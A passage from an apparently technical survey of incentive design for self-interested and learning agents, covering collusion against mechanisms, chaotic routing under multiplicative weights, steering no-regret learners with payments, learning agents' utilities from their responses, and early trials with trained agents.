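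The lie is risky, because if agent 1 had reported −5, agents 2 and 3 would each have had to pay 2 for a project worth 1 to them. But Green and Laffont prove that, for any group size, no efficient rule with honesty as a dominant strategy is safe against collusion by groups of that size. If the designer knows who is colluding with whom, she can treat each group as a single agent. Otherwise her best protection is a large population. In Green and Laffont's model, with normally distributed values, the gain per member from colluding shrinks toward zero as the population grows, provided the group is smaller than roughly the square root of the population.

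A single agent can exploit the same arithmetic by using two names. Suppose one town would lose 3 from a bridge and another would gain 2. If the second town could register as two towns that each report 3, it would get the bridge and pay nothing. A designer can easily count towns, but it is much harder to count the people behind anonymous online accounts.

### A designer who doesn't have to ask

*Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems* (Yan, Ye and colleagues, October 2026) constructs payments that lead self-interested agents to an efficient equilibrium. The payments always sum to zero, and no agent is worse off at that equilibrium than at the one without intervention. This result seems at first to contradict the theorems.

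Each agent i chooses a number xᵢ, such as a price or an output level, and gradually adjusts it in whatever direction raises its own payoff fᵢ. The designer's payments are *linear-quadratic*, meaning that they contain only linear and squared terms in the agents' choices, plus a constant. The linear terms move the equilibrium to the target, and the squared terms can keep the agents from overshooting or cycling. The constants share out the gains. If x⁰ is the old equilibrium, x* the target and W the sum of all the fᵢ, agent i receives

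ηᵢ·[W(x*) − W(x⁰)] + fᵢ(x⁰) − fᵢ(x*)

at the target. The last two terms compensate the agent for the change in its payoff, and ηᵢ is its share of the total gain. The shares sum to 1, so the payments sum to zero, and no agent loses as long as W is at least as high as before.

The theorems apply only when the designer has to learn the agents' payoffs from them, so they don't cover the construction, where she already knows every payoff function and asks for no reports. The only thing she doesn't know about the agents is how fast they react. In the trading example, a designer who knew that c = 0.4 and v = 0.6 could set a price of 0.5, which would be efficient, leave both traders better off and require no subsidy.

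If Yan and colleagues' designer had to ask agents for their payoffs, the agents would again have a reason to misreport them. An agent that overstated its old payoff fᵢ(x⁰) by 1 would raise its own payment by 1 − ηᵢ. The designer could try to infer the payoffs from the agents' behaviour instead, but the paper does not cover that case.

The guarantee that nobody loses applies only once the agents have settled at the target, so some may lose along the way. The paper also assumes that each payoff is strictly concave in the agent's own choice and that W is strictly concave. If there are only two agents and the designer wants to maximise something other than W, such as a weighted sum, she can only aim for outcomes where a small change in one of the two agents' choices would leave W unchanged.

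Individual rationality also protects only the agents in the model. In one simulation, four firms set prices, and the designer maximises a weighted sum of their profits. All four prices rise, by 8% to 30%, while each firm's profit after payments is unchanged. Customers pay the higher prices, but the welfare measure leaves them out because they are not agents in the game.

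## Steering agents that learn from experience

Most of the guarantees so far apply to agents who have already reached an equilibrium. Agents who learn by trial and error may settle on a bad equilibrium when a better one exists, and some never reach an equilibrium.

### Learning that never settles

Two identical roads connect two towns, and each takes 60x minutes when a share x of the drivers uses it. If the drivers split evenly, every journey takes 30 minutes. This split is the only equilibrium and the best outcome, so the price of anarchy is 1. A designer who looked only at equilibria would see no reason to intervene.

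Now suppose the drivers adjust from one day to the next. Each driver gives each road a weight and picks a road at random, with probability proportional to its weight. Under *multiplicative weights*, a form of the exponential-weights method, she cuts a road's weight by a fraction ε for every minute the road took that day. If ε is 5% and one road was ten minutes slower than the other, her odds of choosing the slower road fall by about 40%.

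Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The Route to Chaos in Routing Games*, analyse what happens when all drivers learn this way. Suppose N drivers use two roads that take αNx and βN(1 − x) minutes when a share x is on the first. The share on the first road the next day is

x / [x + (1 − x)·exp(a(x − b))],

where b = β/(α + β) is the equilibrium share and a = (α + β)·N·ln(1/(1 − ε)). The number a measures how strongly the drivers as a group react to an uneven split. It rises with traffic and with the learning rate ε.

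On identical roads, traffic settles at an even split if a is at most 8. Above 8, traffic swings between the roads forever from almost any starting point. For example, when a = 10 and 60% of drivers start on the first road, its share on the next four days is 36%, 70%, 24% and 81%. The swings grow because so many drivers leave the slow road at once that the other road is slower the next day than the one they left.

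| Learning rate ε | a | Share on the first road | Average journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.2 | 50% every day | 30 minutes |
| 7% | 8.7 | 74% and 26% on alternate days | 37 minutes |
| 8% | 10.0 | 86% and 14% on alternate days | 45 minutes |
| 15% | 19.5 | 99% and 1% on alternate days | 59 minutes |

As a grows, the average journey approaches an hour, the longest possible. More traffic destabilises the roads just as faster learning does. At today's traffic level, drivers with ε = 5% settle, but they would start to swing if traffic grew by more than 30%.

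If one road slows down more steeply than the other, the equilibrium becomes unstable once a exceeds 2/[b(1 − b)], which is about 9.5 when the equilibrium puts 70% of drivers on one road. As a rises further, two-day cycles give way to four-day cycles and eventually to chaos. Chotibut and colleagues prove that for every b other than 1/2, large enough values of a produce cycles of every length. They also prove that there are then uncountably many starting points such that traffic from any two of them repeatedly comes arbitrarily close together and then moves apart. They extend the analysis to more than two roads, polynomial travel times, drivers who differ from one another, and atomic games with many agents.

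Throughout, the average share of drivers on each road still converges to the equilibrium share. Under the update rule, the logarithm of the odds of taking the first road falls by a(x − b) each day. The odds stay within fixed limits, so these changes must average out to zero and x must average b. At ε = 8%, each of the identical roads therefore takes 30 minutes on average, and so would the daily trip of a driver who always took the same road. The drivers who keep adjusting average 45 minutes, because each day most of them are on the crowded road. A traffic survey that reported only monthly averages for each road would not show this extra delay.

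### How this fits with the no-regret guarantees

These drivers' regret stays at 15 minutes a day, so they are not no-regret learners, and the price-of-anarchy bounds for such learners don't apply to them. The exponential-weights guarantee requires a learning rate that shrinks as the number of rounds grows, but here ε is fixed.

A shrinking ε restores the guarantee, but the guarantee may take a long time to become useful. The regret bound given earlier, 2√(ln k / T), is in units of the highest possible cost, which here is an hour. The bound therefore takes about 10,000 mornings, or 40 years of commuting, to fall to one minute. Growing traffic can also cancel out the slower learning. If ε falls in proportion to 1/√n by day n, traffic that grows in proportion to √n can keep a above the threshold forever.

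The 40-year figure is a worst case, though. With ε fixed at 5% and 60% of drivers starting on one road, after four days the split is within one percentage point of even. Many commuters probably react too little to cause cycles, as the Singapore students' settled habits suggest. Software can react much faster. Chotibut and colleagues cite simulations in which 20 mobile devices learned which of three wireless networks to use. Multiplicative weights and a related algorithm failed to settle, and both did worse than a simple greedy rule.

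A toll can make the swings worse. On the identical roads, the marginal-cost toll is worth 60x minutes, the same as the travel time. It leaves the equilibrium unchanged, but time and toll together are twice the travel time on each road, so a doubles. If drivers with ε = 5% learn from time and toll together, a rises from 6.2 to 12.3 and they start to swing. A fixed toll of 30 minutes on both roads does not have this effect. This is a disadvantage of tolls that vary with traffic, although they work better than fixed tolls when the designer has misjudged price sensitivity.

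### Steering toward a better equilibrium

Zhang and colleagues ask whether a designer can move agents to a chosen equilibrium if all she knows about their behaviour is that their regret vanishes. They don't assume any particular learning method.

A *stag hunt* shows why she might want to. Two hunters each choose between stag, which takes both of them to catch, and hare. Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, use these payoffs for each hunter:

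| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunts stag | 1 | 0 |
| Hunts hare | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The stag hunt has two equilibria, one in which both hunters choose stag and one in which both choose hare. Stag is the better choice only if the other hunter chooses it more than two thirds of the time, so two learners who start by choosing each option equally often tend to drift toward hare. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation of a similar game, learners reached the worse equilibrium from three of four starting points.

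In the *steering problem*, agents play the same game for T rounds. The designer knows the game, whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and wants the agents to play a target equilibrium. She also knows that each agent's total regret is at most R(T), where R(T) grows more slowly than T. Before each round, she sets payments between 0 and a cap P that depend on what everyone does. Steering succeeds if the average payment and the share of rounds off target both tend to zero as T grows.

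When all agents choose at once, each agent who plays its part of the target receives a small bonus α. If any of the others fails to play its part, the agent receives 1 + α instead. The hunters then face these payoffs:

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunts stag | 1 + α | 1 + α |
| Hunts hare | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The payment of 1, the same kind of promise as in k-implementation, compensates an agent for the others' deviations. It ensures that no action is better than the target action, but in some games another action may be equally good, and an agent can choose it any number of times without regret. The bonus breaks such ties, so an agent loses at least α in each round it chooses a different action.

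### How fast steering works

Suppose each agent's average regret, counting payments, is at most T^(−1/2), and let δ be the share of rounds in which it is off target. By always playing the target action it would have gained at least αδ per round. This gain can't exceed its regret, so

δ ≤ T^(−1/2)/α.

With two agents, each receives at most α per round plus 1 whenever the other is off target. The average payment is therefore at most

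α + T^(−1/2)/α.

A large bonus is expensive, but a small one allows more deviations, which require more compensation. The two costs are equal at α = T^(−1/4), where both the deviations and the payments are of order T^(−1/4).

| Rounds T | Bonus α | Most rounds off target, per agent | Highest average payment | Highest total per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.2 | 2,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.032 | 3.2% | 0.063 | 63,000 |
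| 100,000,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.02 | 2,000,000 |

Halving the average payment takes 16 times as many rounds, and the total payment keeps growing. In the stag hunt, each hunter gets 0.4 more per round in the better equilibrium, and the bound on the average payment falls below 0.4 once the number of rounds, T, exceeds 625.

This rate allows for ties, which the stag hunt doesn't have. Compensation alone makes stag better than hare by at least 0.3, so the designer can set α to zero. Over 10,000 rounds, each hunter is then off target at most 3.3% of the time and receives at most 333 in total, instead of 2,000.

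More agents make steering slower, because a deviation by any one of them triggers compensation for all the others. With n agents, the second term in the payment bound is n − 1 times as large as with two, and keeping the same bound takes (n − 1)² times as many rounds. Steering 101 agents therefore takes 10,000 times as many rounds as steering two. On a road with thousands of drivers, where one deviation barely delays anyone, paying everybody the full compensation would be wasteful.

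### Why a fixed budget runs out

Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed total budget is enough for every number of rounds T. In the stag hunt, two hunters who both choose hare have no regret unless the designer offers one of them more than 0.6 for hunting stag alone. If she does, that hunter can hunt stag for one round and take the money, and both can go back to hare when the offer ends. A budget of 60 pays for fewer than 100 such rounds. The total regret from those rounds stays fixed as T grows, so the average per round becomes negligible. The hunters therefore count as no-regret learners even though they hunt hare almost all the time.

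The argument works only if the hunters are about as uncooperative as the assumption allows. But two hunters who use multiplicative weights would stay with stag once both chose it more than two thirds of the time, so a designer who knew they used this method could stop paying at that point.

### When the designer sees only what happened

In a game with several stages, an agent's strategy includes what it would do in situations that never come up. If the designer can see complete strategies, she can pay each agent for the difference that the others' deviations make to its payoff. Together with the bonus, these payments achieve the same T^(−1/4) rate under a constant cap. If she sees only the path of play, no constant cap works in every game.

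Suppose there are 100 hunters and 101 equally likely situations. In each of the first 100, a different hunter chooses alone and gets 1/2 for hare and nothing for stag. In the last one, all the hunters choose in turn, starting with a random one. If anyone chooses hare, the hunt ends and nobody gets anything. If everyone chooses stag, each gets 1. A hunter never knows which situation she is in. Everyone choosing stag is the best equilibrium, but everyone choosing hare is also an equilibrium.

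If everyone is choosing hare, the designer has two ways to make a hunter switch. She can pay for choosing stag alone, but then she would have to keep paying in the good equilibrium. Or she can pay a hunter who starts the group hunt with stag and sees the next one end it. That would happen only once in 10,100 rounds, while the hunter would give up 1/2 once in every 101 rounds. The payment would therefore have to exceed 50, and it would have to be larger with more hunters.

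Zhang and colleagues solve this by letting the cap grow with T. If everyone follows the target, each agent gets α. If someone doesn't, each agent who did follow it gets a large payment P. This gives agents a strong reason to stay on target when somebody else leaves it, so those who deviate do so almost alone. An agent who deviates alone from an equilibrium gains nothing by it and loses α. The target still isn't dominant, which is impossible here with payments that vanish on average. With α of order T^(−1/8) and P of order T^(1/8), average payments fall as T^(−1/8), so halving them takes 256 times as many rounds.

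### Targets that need advice or permanent payments

Some equilibria require agents to randomise, and payments alone may not be able to steer agents to them. Suppose two agents each choose A or B. Each gains 1 if they match and loses 1 if they don't, while a bystander loses 10 if they match. The three payoffs add up to −8 when the agents match and −2 when they don't. In the best equilibrium, both agents toss a coin, and the total averages −5. But the agents have no regret if they match every time, and the designer must offer one of them more than 2 to switch. Zhang and colleagues show that, whatever payments the designer offers, the resulting game has an equilibrium in which the agents either match too often or collect substantial sums.

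The designer can solve this problem by tossing the coins herself and privately telling each agent what to choose. Following the advice is a definite action that she can reward, so the same payments work as before. She can steer agents this way to any *Bayes-correlated equilibrium*, meaning an advice scheme that satisfies the obedience constraints. These constraints only make following the advice an equilibrium, and the payments ensure that learners reach it.

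If the target isn't an equilibrium, the payments can never fall to zero. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a game with two investors. Suppose an investor earns 1 by investing alone and nothing by staying out. If both invest, each earns 2 in good times and loses 4 in bad times, which are equally likely. The designer wants both to invest every time, but each would then lose 1 on average.

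No public signal changes this average, so after at least one message an investor would do better to stay out. The designer must therefore pay each investor at least 1 per round on average, forever. Announcing the state would double this minimum, because she would have to pay 4 in every bad round and could recover nothing in good ones.

### Finding the best equilibrium along the way

A designer may know what she wants to maximise without knowing which equilibrium achieves it. Computing the best equilibrium in advance can be slow in a large game. Zhang and colleagues let her search for it while she steers the agents, using a no-regret algorithm of her own to choose the advice. The algorithm scores each advice scheme by her objective, minus a penalty for what agents gain by disobeying.

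| Designer's task | What she sees | Average payment | Distance from target play | Cap on payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer to a known equilibrium | Complete strategies | T^(−1/4) | T^(−1/4) | Constant |
| Steer to a known equilibrium | Path of play only | T^(−1/8) | T^(−1/4) | Grows as T^(1/8) |
| Find the best equilibrium while steering | Complete strategies | T^(−1/6) | T^(−1/6) | Constant |

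In games where all players move once, simultaneously, a designer who sees the path of play does as well as one who sees complete strategies. Zhang and colleagues left open whether a designer who sees only the path can find the best equilibrium while steering in multi-stage games. Yorulmaz and Başar show that she can, even when payoffs are unknown, if agents keep a separate learning record for each context she sets up and have no regret in any of them.

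### Experiments

Zhang and colleagues used four small games to test the rule for designers who see only the path of play. The first was a three-player version of Kuhn poker, a very simple form of poker. In the second, a smuggler could bribe a sheriff not to inspect the cargo. The third was a version of Battleship. In the fourth, two drivers competed for ride requests on a small road network and earned nothing if they reached a passenger at the same time. The agents learned with CFR+, a standard no-regret algorithm for such games. The designer computed the best equilibrium in advance and paid nothing for the first ten rounds.

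Steering moved the agents toward the best outcome in every game. Larger caps brought them there faster but cost more. In most cases the agents reached the exact target in a finite number of rounds with a small constant cap, so they were much easier to steer than worst-case learners. The theorem's values for α and P were too extreme to be practical, so Zhang and colleagues kept P constant and adjusted α based on how far the agents were from the target. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee these results, and other learning algorithms might respond differently.

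### What the designer has to assume

The designer bases the bonus on a limit on regret, which she may misjudge. If she expects an average regret of 0.01, she sets α to 0.1 and expects each agent to be off target at most 10% of the time. If average regret is actually 0.05, that bound rises to 50%, and the bound on average payments with two agents rises from 0.2 to 0.6.

Steering can work even on some learners whose regret would not vanish otherwise, such as the drivers with a fixed ε. Once a target action is dominant, multiplicative weights raises its odds in every round, whatever the other drivers do, so the swings fade. But the designer would have to assign each driver a road and pay drivers individually, which is much harder than putting up a toll booth.

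The game also has to stay the same. If stags become scarcer and hunting them together yields each hunter 0.65 instead of 1, a hunter would rather switch to hare, which yields 0.7. Stag is then no longer an equilibrium, and the designer has to pay each hunter at least 0.05 in every round to keep them there. If she doesn't notice the change, compensation alone no longer makes stag dominant.

Finally, the agents must not collude to collect the designer's payments, which is also a danger with one-off promises. Suppose the designer pays 8 instead of 1 to a hunter who hunts stag alone, as she might with the rule for multi-stage games, and adds a bonus of 0.1. If both hunt stag, each gets 1.1. If they take turns hunting hare, one gets 8 and the other 0.7, an average of 4.35 each. By the usual definition, each hunter then has a regret of 0.2 per round, because stag would have paid 1.1 instead of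 0.7 in the half of the rounds when that hunter chose hare. The theorem excludes hunters with this regret, although they earn about four times as much as hunters with none.

All of these methods also require the authority to change what agents earn. *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games* (2026) notes that an ordinary player in a decentralised or competitive setting usually lacks this authority, and studies what such a player can achieve through its own moves alone. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) also studies steering without payments. Yorulmaz and Başar credit it with proving that a leader can't steer a learning follower this way without certain information about the follower.

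## Finding the right payments without knowing what the agents want

To steer the two hunters, the designer had to know how much each gained by hunting hare. She could ask, but agents who know how she will use their answers have a reason to exaggerate. She can also offer payments and infer the agents' preferences from how they respond.

### Why raising the payment until the agent switches fails

Suppose an agent chooses in every round between A, which is worth 0.7 to it, and B, which is worth 0.3. The designer wants to know the difference, 0.4, because she would have to pay that much to get the agent to choose B. She could raise the payment for B until the agent switches, which works if the agent compares the two actions afresh each round.

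But many learners compare totals over all past rounds. After 1,000 rounds without payments, A's total is 400 higher than B's. If the designer now pays 0.5 for B, B becomes better by 0.1 a round and needs 4,000 rounds to catch up. A designer who gave up after 1,000 of those rounds would wrongly conclude that the difference is more than 0.5 a round.

Agents that react quickly cause a different problem. Suppose that for 1,000 rounds the designer pays 1.4 whenever the agent chooses B, then pays nothing for another 1,000, and the agent always picks whichever action is better at the time. It ends up 400 ahead of an agent that always chose B, and 1,000 ahead of one that always chose A. It could now choose badly for hundreds of rounds and still have no regret, so the designer can learn nothing from its choices in those rounds.

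### Playing against the agent

*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) solves this by setting up a *zero-sum game* between the designer and the agent, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The agent tries to get a high reward, which is its utility plus the payment, and the designer sets the payments to keep that reward low. She can't pay nothing, because the payments she offers for the m actions must each be between 0 and 2 and add up to m.

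With two actions, the designer offers 1 − d for A and 1 + d for B. The agent's reward is then 1.7 − d from A and 1.3 + d from B. The designer does best with d = 0.2, which makes both rewards 1.5, since any other d would let the agent earn more than 1.5 from one action. The payments are then 0.8 for A and 1.2 for B, so B pays 0.4 more, which offsets its being worth 0.4 less to the agent.

The designer doesn't know that d should be 0.2, but she can find it as follows.

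1. Offer a payment of 1 for each action.
2. See what the agent chooses.
3. Lower the payment for that action slightly and raise the others to keep the total the same.
4. Repeat for T rounds and take the average of the payments.

Over 10,000 rounds, the method changes d by about 0.007 at a time. The average is accurate even if the agent reacts slowly. Let D be the average of d, r the agent's average regret and r₀ the designer's. By always choosing A the agent would have earned 1.7 − D per round, and by always choosing B it would have earned 1.3 + D, so it earned at least the larger of these minus r. If the designer had kept d at 0.2 throughout, the agent would have earned 1.5 whatever it did, so it earned at most 1.5 + r₀. Together these give

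1.7 − D ≤ 1.5 + r + r₀ and 1.3 + D ≤ 1.5 + r + r₀,

which puts D within r + r₀ of 0.2. After 10,000 rounds r₀ is at most about 0.005. If r is at most 0.01, the designer's estimate of the difference in utility, 2D, is off by at most about 0.03.

The agent also can't build up a lead that would let it ignore the payments. Whatever D is, one of the two actions would have earned at least 1.5 per round, and the agent earned at most r₀ more than that.

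The designer pays about 1 per round for this information, which is more than either action is worth to the agent, so 10,000 rounds cost her about 10,000. Zhang, Chen and colleagues show that in some games every method requires a total payment roughly proportional to the number of rounds.

### What behaviour can reveal

The designer learns only differences in utility. If both actions were worth 0.2 more, the agent would behave the same way. With several agents, she can't learn any part of an agent's utility that depends only on what the others do.

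This matters because that part can include the externality. A firm downstream of a polluter may suffer from the waste but be unable to avoid it. Its choices are then the same whether the damage is large or small, so no payment for those choices will reveal how much the pollution harms it. The designer in Zhang, Chen and colleagues' model doesn't face this problem, because she already knows her own objective and needs the agents' utilities only to predict their behaviour. A designer who wants to minimise social cost has to find out about such harm in some other way.

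To learn the utilities of several agents, the designer studies them one at a time. She privately tells each of the others which action to take and pays it 2 for doing so. Since no two actions differ by more than 1 in utility, obeying is better by at least 1. She repeats this for every agent and every combination of the others' actions. The number of rounds is polynomial in M, the number of combinations of all the agents' actions, but M grows exponentially with the number of agents. Twenty agents with two actions each have over a million combinations and about ten million utility differences to learn. The method therefore suits a few large agents much better than all the drivers in a city.

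The number of rounds needed to keep the error below ε grows as 1/ε², so halving the error takes four times as many rounds. No method can improve on this rate, because an agent whose total regret over T rounds may be as high as C√T can behave exactly as if its utilities differed from the true ones by C/(2√T), and the designer can't tell. With C = 1 and 10,000 rounds, no method can guarantee an error below 0.005.

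Once she has the estimates, the designer can steer the agents as if she knew the game, adding a little to each payment to cover the remaining error. She may also choose an outcome that requires permanent payments if it is worth more to her than it costs. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that her average result, net of payments, is at most order T^(−1/4) below the best possible, so in the long run she does as well as a designer who knew the utilities from the start.

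### Testing payments in fresh contexts

Raising a payment until the agent switches can still work if the agent starts learning afresh at each new payment. Yorulmaz and Başar assume that the designer can announce a *context*, a label for the current rounds, and that agents keep a separate learning record for each label.

In the example with A and B, the designer at first knows only that the difference is between 0 and 1. She tests payments of 0.25 and 0.75 for B, each for 256 rounds in its own context. The results below assume that total regret in each context is at most 16 (the square root of 256).

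- At 0.75, choosing A costs the agent 0.35, so it can do so at most 45 times. It chooses B in over 80% of the rounds, and the designer can conclude that the difference is at most 0.83.
- At 0.25, choosing B costs only 0.15, so the agent may do so in up to 41% of the rounds. The designer treats anything between 25% and 75% as inconclusive.

She uses two payments because she learns little from the agent's choices when a payment is close to the true difference and the agent is nearly indifferent, and the two payments can't both be that close. Each pair of tests removes at least a sixth of the remaining range, and the tests get longer as the range shrinks. The total number of rounds again grows as 1/ε², but now only in proportion to M instead of a higher power of M.

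Games with several stages are harder if the designer sees only the moves actually played, because an agent's regret also depends on what the others would have done in situations that never came up. Yorulmaz and Başar therefore pay the agent under study extra whenever another agent strays from its assigned actions, enough to make up for any harm the straying could do. Their method takes up to a hundred times as many rounds to test a situation that is ten times as rare.

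They combine these tests with steering in a procedure called Learn-Compute-Steer:

- **Learn.** Some rounds are set aside for tests, about 1,000 of the first 10,000 and a million of the first 100 million. Each time the designer completes a full set of estimates, she starts another with half the permitted error.
- **Compute.** After every round, one algorithm shifts her recommendations toward outcomes she prefers. A second looks for the deviation that would tempt the agents most, according to the latest estimates, and penalises recommendations that invite it.
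- **Steer.** In the other rounds, she sends recommendations based on the average so far, with the same kind of small bonus and large compensation payment as in a multi-stage game she knows.

Over T rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, the distance from recommended play and the shortfall in the designer's objective both shrink as T^(−1/4), and average payments shrink as T^(−1/8). A designer who knew the target from the start and saw only the path of play would get the same powers of T. These rates are slow. With two agents and 100 million rounds, the bonus is still 0.1 and the compensation is 160, in a game where no outcome is worth more than 1 to any agent.

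The stag hunt experiments went faster. The agents began to follow recommendations after the first few updates, and most of the remaining time went into improving the recommendations. In two-player Kuhn poker, after an initial period of adjustment, the shortfall, the payments and the distance from recommended play all fell over 50,000 steering rounds.

The separate learning records are a strong assumption. A program can easily keep one record per label, but a person who earned 0.75 for choosing B yesterday will probably remember it when the label changes and the offer drops to 0.25. Zhang, Chen and colleagues need the same assumption when there are several agents, and they leave open whether payments alone would be enough.

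### A designer who cannot pay

*Learning to Steer Learners in Games* studies a player, the leader, who can influence a learner only through her own actions. She wants to earn as much as she could by committing to the best fixed mix of actions and letting the learner respond. A theorem in the paper implies that no method achieves this against every no-regret learner, even if she knows that the learner's payoff table is one of two.

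In this version of the construction, the leader chooses Top or Bottom and the learner chooses Left or Right.

| Choices | Leader earns | Type 1 learner earns | Type 2 learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top, Left | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Top, Right | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Bottom, Left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom, Right | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

A type 1 learner always prefers Right, so the leader should play Bottom and earn 0.1. A type 2 learner prefers Left if the leader plays Top more than half the time. By doing that, the leader can earn almost 0.5.

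But a type 2 learner can imitate type 1 by always choosing Right. As long as the leader mostly plays Bottom, Right is the best action in hindsight and the learner has no regret. To expose it, the leader would have to play Top often, which would lower her payoff by 0.1 each time if the learner were really type 1. The learner adds up these losses and switches to an ordinary no-regret algorithm if the total passes a limit. For any leader who does well against type 1, the limit can be set high enough that she rarely reaches it but still negligible compared with the number of rounds. She then earns about 0.1 per round against type 2 instead of 0.5.

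The construction works only if the leader doesn't know how quickly the learner's regret shrinks. Suppose she knew that total regret over 10,000 rounds was at most 100. She could then tell the two types apart by playing Top for the first 1,200 rounds. Type 2 could choose Right at most 100 times in those rounds, while type 1 would have to choose it at least 200 times. Zhang, Chen and colleagues assume a regret limit of this kind, so the two results differ in more than payments.

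Knowing how the learner updates its choices can also be enough. If a learner with two actions always shifts toward the one that would have done better in the last round, the leader can tell from each shift which action that was. She can then search for the mix at which the learner is indifferent and stay slightly to one side of it. If the learner uses stochastic mirror ascent with a known step size, she can infer its payoffs from each change in its behaviour.

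### Agents who choose a quantity

When agents choose a number, such as how much electricity to use, each response reveals more. In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization*, Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026) consider agents who each minimise ℓ(x) + p·x, where x is the agent's choice, ℓ is its private cost function and p is a price set by the designer. At the chosen x, the slope of ℓ equals −p, so the designer learns the slope at one point from each price.

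For example, suppose the designer knows that ℓ(x) = ux + vx² but doesn't know u and v. A household uses 3 units when p = 0 and 2.5 units when p = 1. Since the household chooses x so that ℓ′(x) = −p, we have u + 6v = 0 and u + 5v = −1, so v = 1 and u = −6. To bring use down to 2 units, the designer should set p = 2.

With noisy data, she needs many observations and fits u and v by least squares. If she always set the price from her latest estimate, it would soon hardly change, and she would keep learning the slope at almost the same point. Vasileiou and colleagues' algorithm therefore sets random prices whenever it has gathered less information than a schedule requires, and otherwise uses the estimate. They measure regret as the total squared distance between the agents' choices and the target, and prove that it is of order t^(2/3)·log t after t rounds, so the average regret per round tends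 to zero. The size of the random prices also matters. In simulations with small ones, the average barely fell over the whole run.

These agents respond at once to the current price, so the designer doesn't have to account for their memory. They also don't affect one another. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows agents to affect one another through a shared environment, such as a polluted lake, which changes over a season in response to everyone's actions. The designer announces taxes and subsidies at the start of each season, sees a noisy record of what happened and updates her estimates. She also adds random changes to the payments, making these changes smaller over time.

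Average social cost approaches the minimum and the average budget approaches balance, but the guaranteed speed falls sharply as n, the number of variables that describe the environment, increases. With the best choice of random changes, the bound on excess social cost falls roughly as H^(−1/(2n+1)) after H seasons. Halving the bound takes 8 times as many seasons with one variable and about 2,000 times as many with five. The agents must also play the exact equilibrium for the announced payments every season, even while the designer is still learning what they want.

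Sometimes the agents don't know what they want either. *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* (Liu and Ratliff, 2025) gives the example of a website that offers discounts to a shopper who is still finding out which products she likes. She adds each product's discount to her average experience with it so far and picks the product with the highest total. One bad experience can put her off a good product, and she won't correct her opinion unless a discount persuades her to try it again. The discount needed therefore changes as she learns.

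Liu and Ratliff measure the website's regret against one that always knows the shopper's current averages and offers the smallest discount that works. If rewards for each product come from a fixed distribution, total regret over T rounds is of order √T, or T^(2/3) if she sometimes picks products at random. The best earlier bound for random picking was of order T^(11/12), even though it assumed a shopper who otherwise knew her true preferences. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the three bounds correspond to average losses of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.32 per round.

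### Agents who hide what they want

A type 2 learner that passes for type 1 earns 1 per round, compared with about 0.5 if the leader knew its type. Agents who expect the designer to use what she learns may therefore mislead her on purpose.

Suppose the agent that chooses between A and B knows that, after 10,000 rounds of learning, the designer will pay it just enough to choose B. It behaves as if the difference were 0.8 instead of 0.4. The payments settle at 0.6 for A and 1.4 for B, and it chooses each half the time. Its average reward at these payments is 1.5, the same as if it had behaved honestly. After the learning rounds end, the designer pays it 0.8 per round instead of 0.4.

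Like the hunters who took turns collecting the designer's payments, this agent has regret by the usual definition, so guarantees for no-regret learners don't cover it. Always choosing B would have earned it more only if the designer had kept the payments the same, but she would have lowered them. Vasileiou and colleagues also rule out such foresight, because their agents respond only to the current price.

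A designer can use delay to deter agents from refusing an offer to get a higher one later, if they care less about the distant future. Suppose she tests an offer of 0.6 for B for 256 rounds, and will offer 1 later if the agent refuses. An agent that values each round 0.1% less than the one before loses about 45 by refusing and gains about 310 from the higher payments. If the designer stops all payments for 2,500 rounds after the test, the gain shrinks to about 25, so refusing leaves the agent worse off. The delay does not deter an agent that values all rounds equally and expects to stay long enough. For such agents, she could use what she learns from one group to set the payments for another, so that no agent's behaviour affects its own payment. That works only if the two groups want roughly the same things.

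## Trials with trained and language-model agents

Theorems about incentives assume that agents play an equilibrium, have no regret or respond immediately to the current price. Trials with artificial agents can show whether an incentive still works on agents that may not meet these assumptions. Earlier trials used *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and gradually shifts toward those that earn more. Recent trials use language models, which read the rules of a game in plain English and reply with a choice.

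### Agents that learn to pay one another

Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, let each agent reward the others instead of using a separate designer. In their two-agent Escape Room game, one agent can gain 10 by leaving through a door, but only if the other pulls a lever. An agent loses 1 for pulling the lever or for moving while the door is shut. The highest combined reward is 9, but an agent gains from pulling the lever only if the other gives it a reward of more than 1.

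Ordinary reinforcement-learning agents never learned this. They stayed where they were or walked to the closed door. Giving them an extra action, "reward the other agent", helped in only some runs. This is because a reward changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it, usually several episodes later. The agent that gives the reward loses out immediately, and the benefit comes too late for that agent to connect the two.

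Yang and colleagues' solution puts one optimisation inside another:

1. The agents play an episode, and each pays the others according to its own payment rule.
2. Each agent adjusts its behaviour to earn more, counting the payments it received.
3. They play again with the adjusted behaviour.
4. Each agent calculates how a small change in its payment rule would have altered the others' adjustments in step 2, and so its own earnings in step 3. It changes the rule in the direction that raises those earnings, minus the cost of the payments.

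Let ηᵢ be the settings of agent i's payment rule, θⱼ the settings of agent j's behaviour after step 2, and Jᵢ what agent i earns from the game itself. The effect of the rule on those earnings is then

Σ (∂θⱼ/∂ηᵢ)·(∂Jᵢ/∂θⱼ), summing over every agent j except i.

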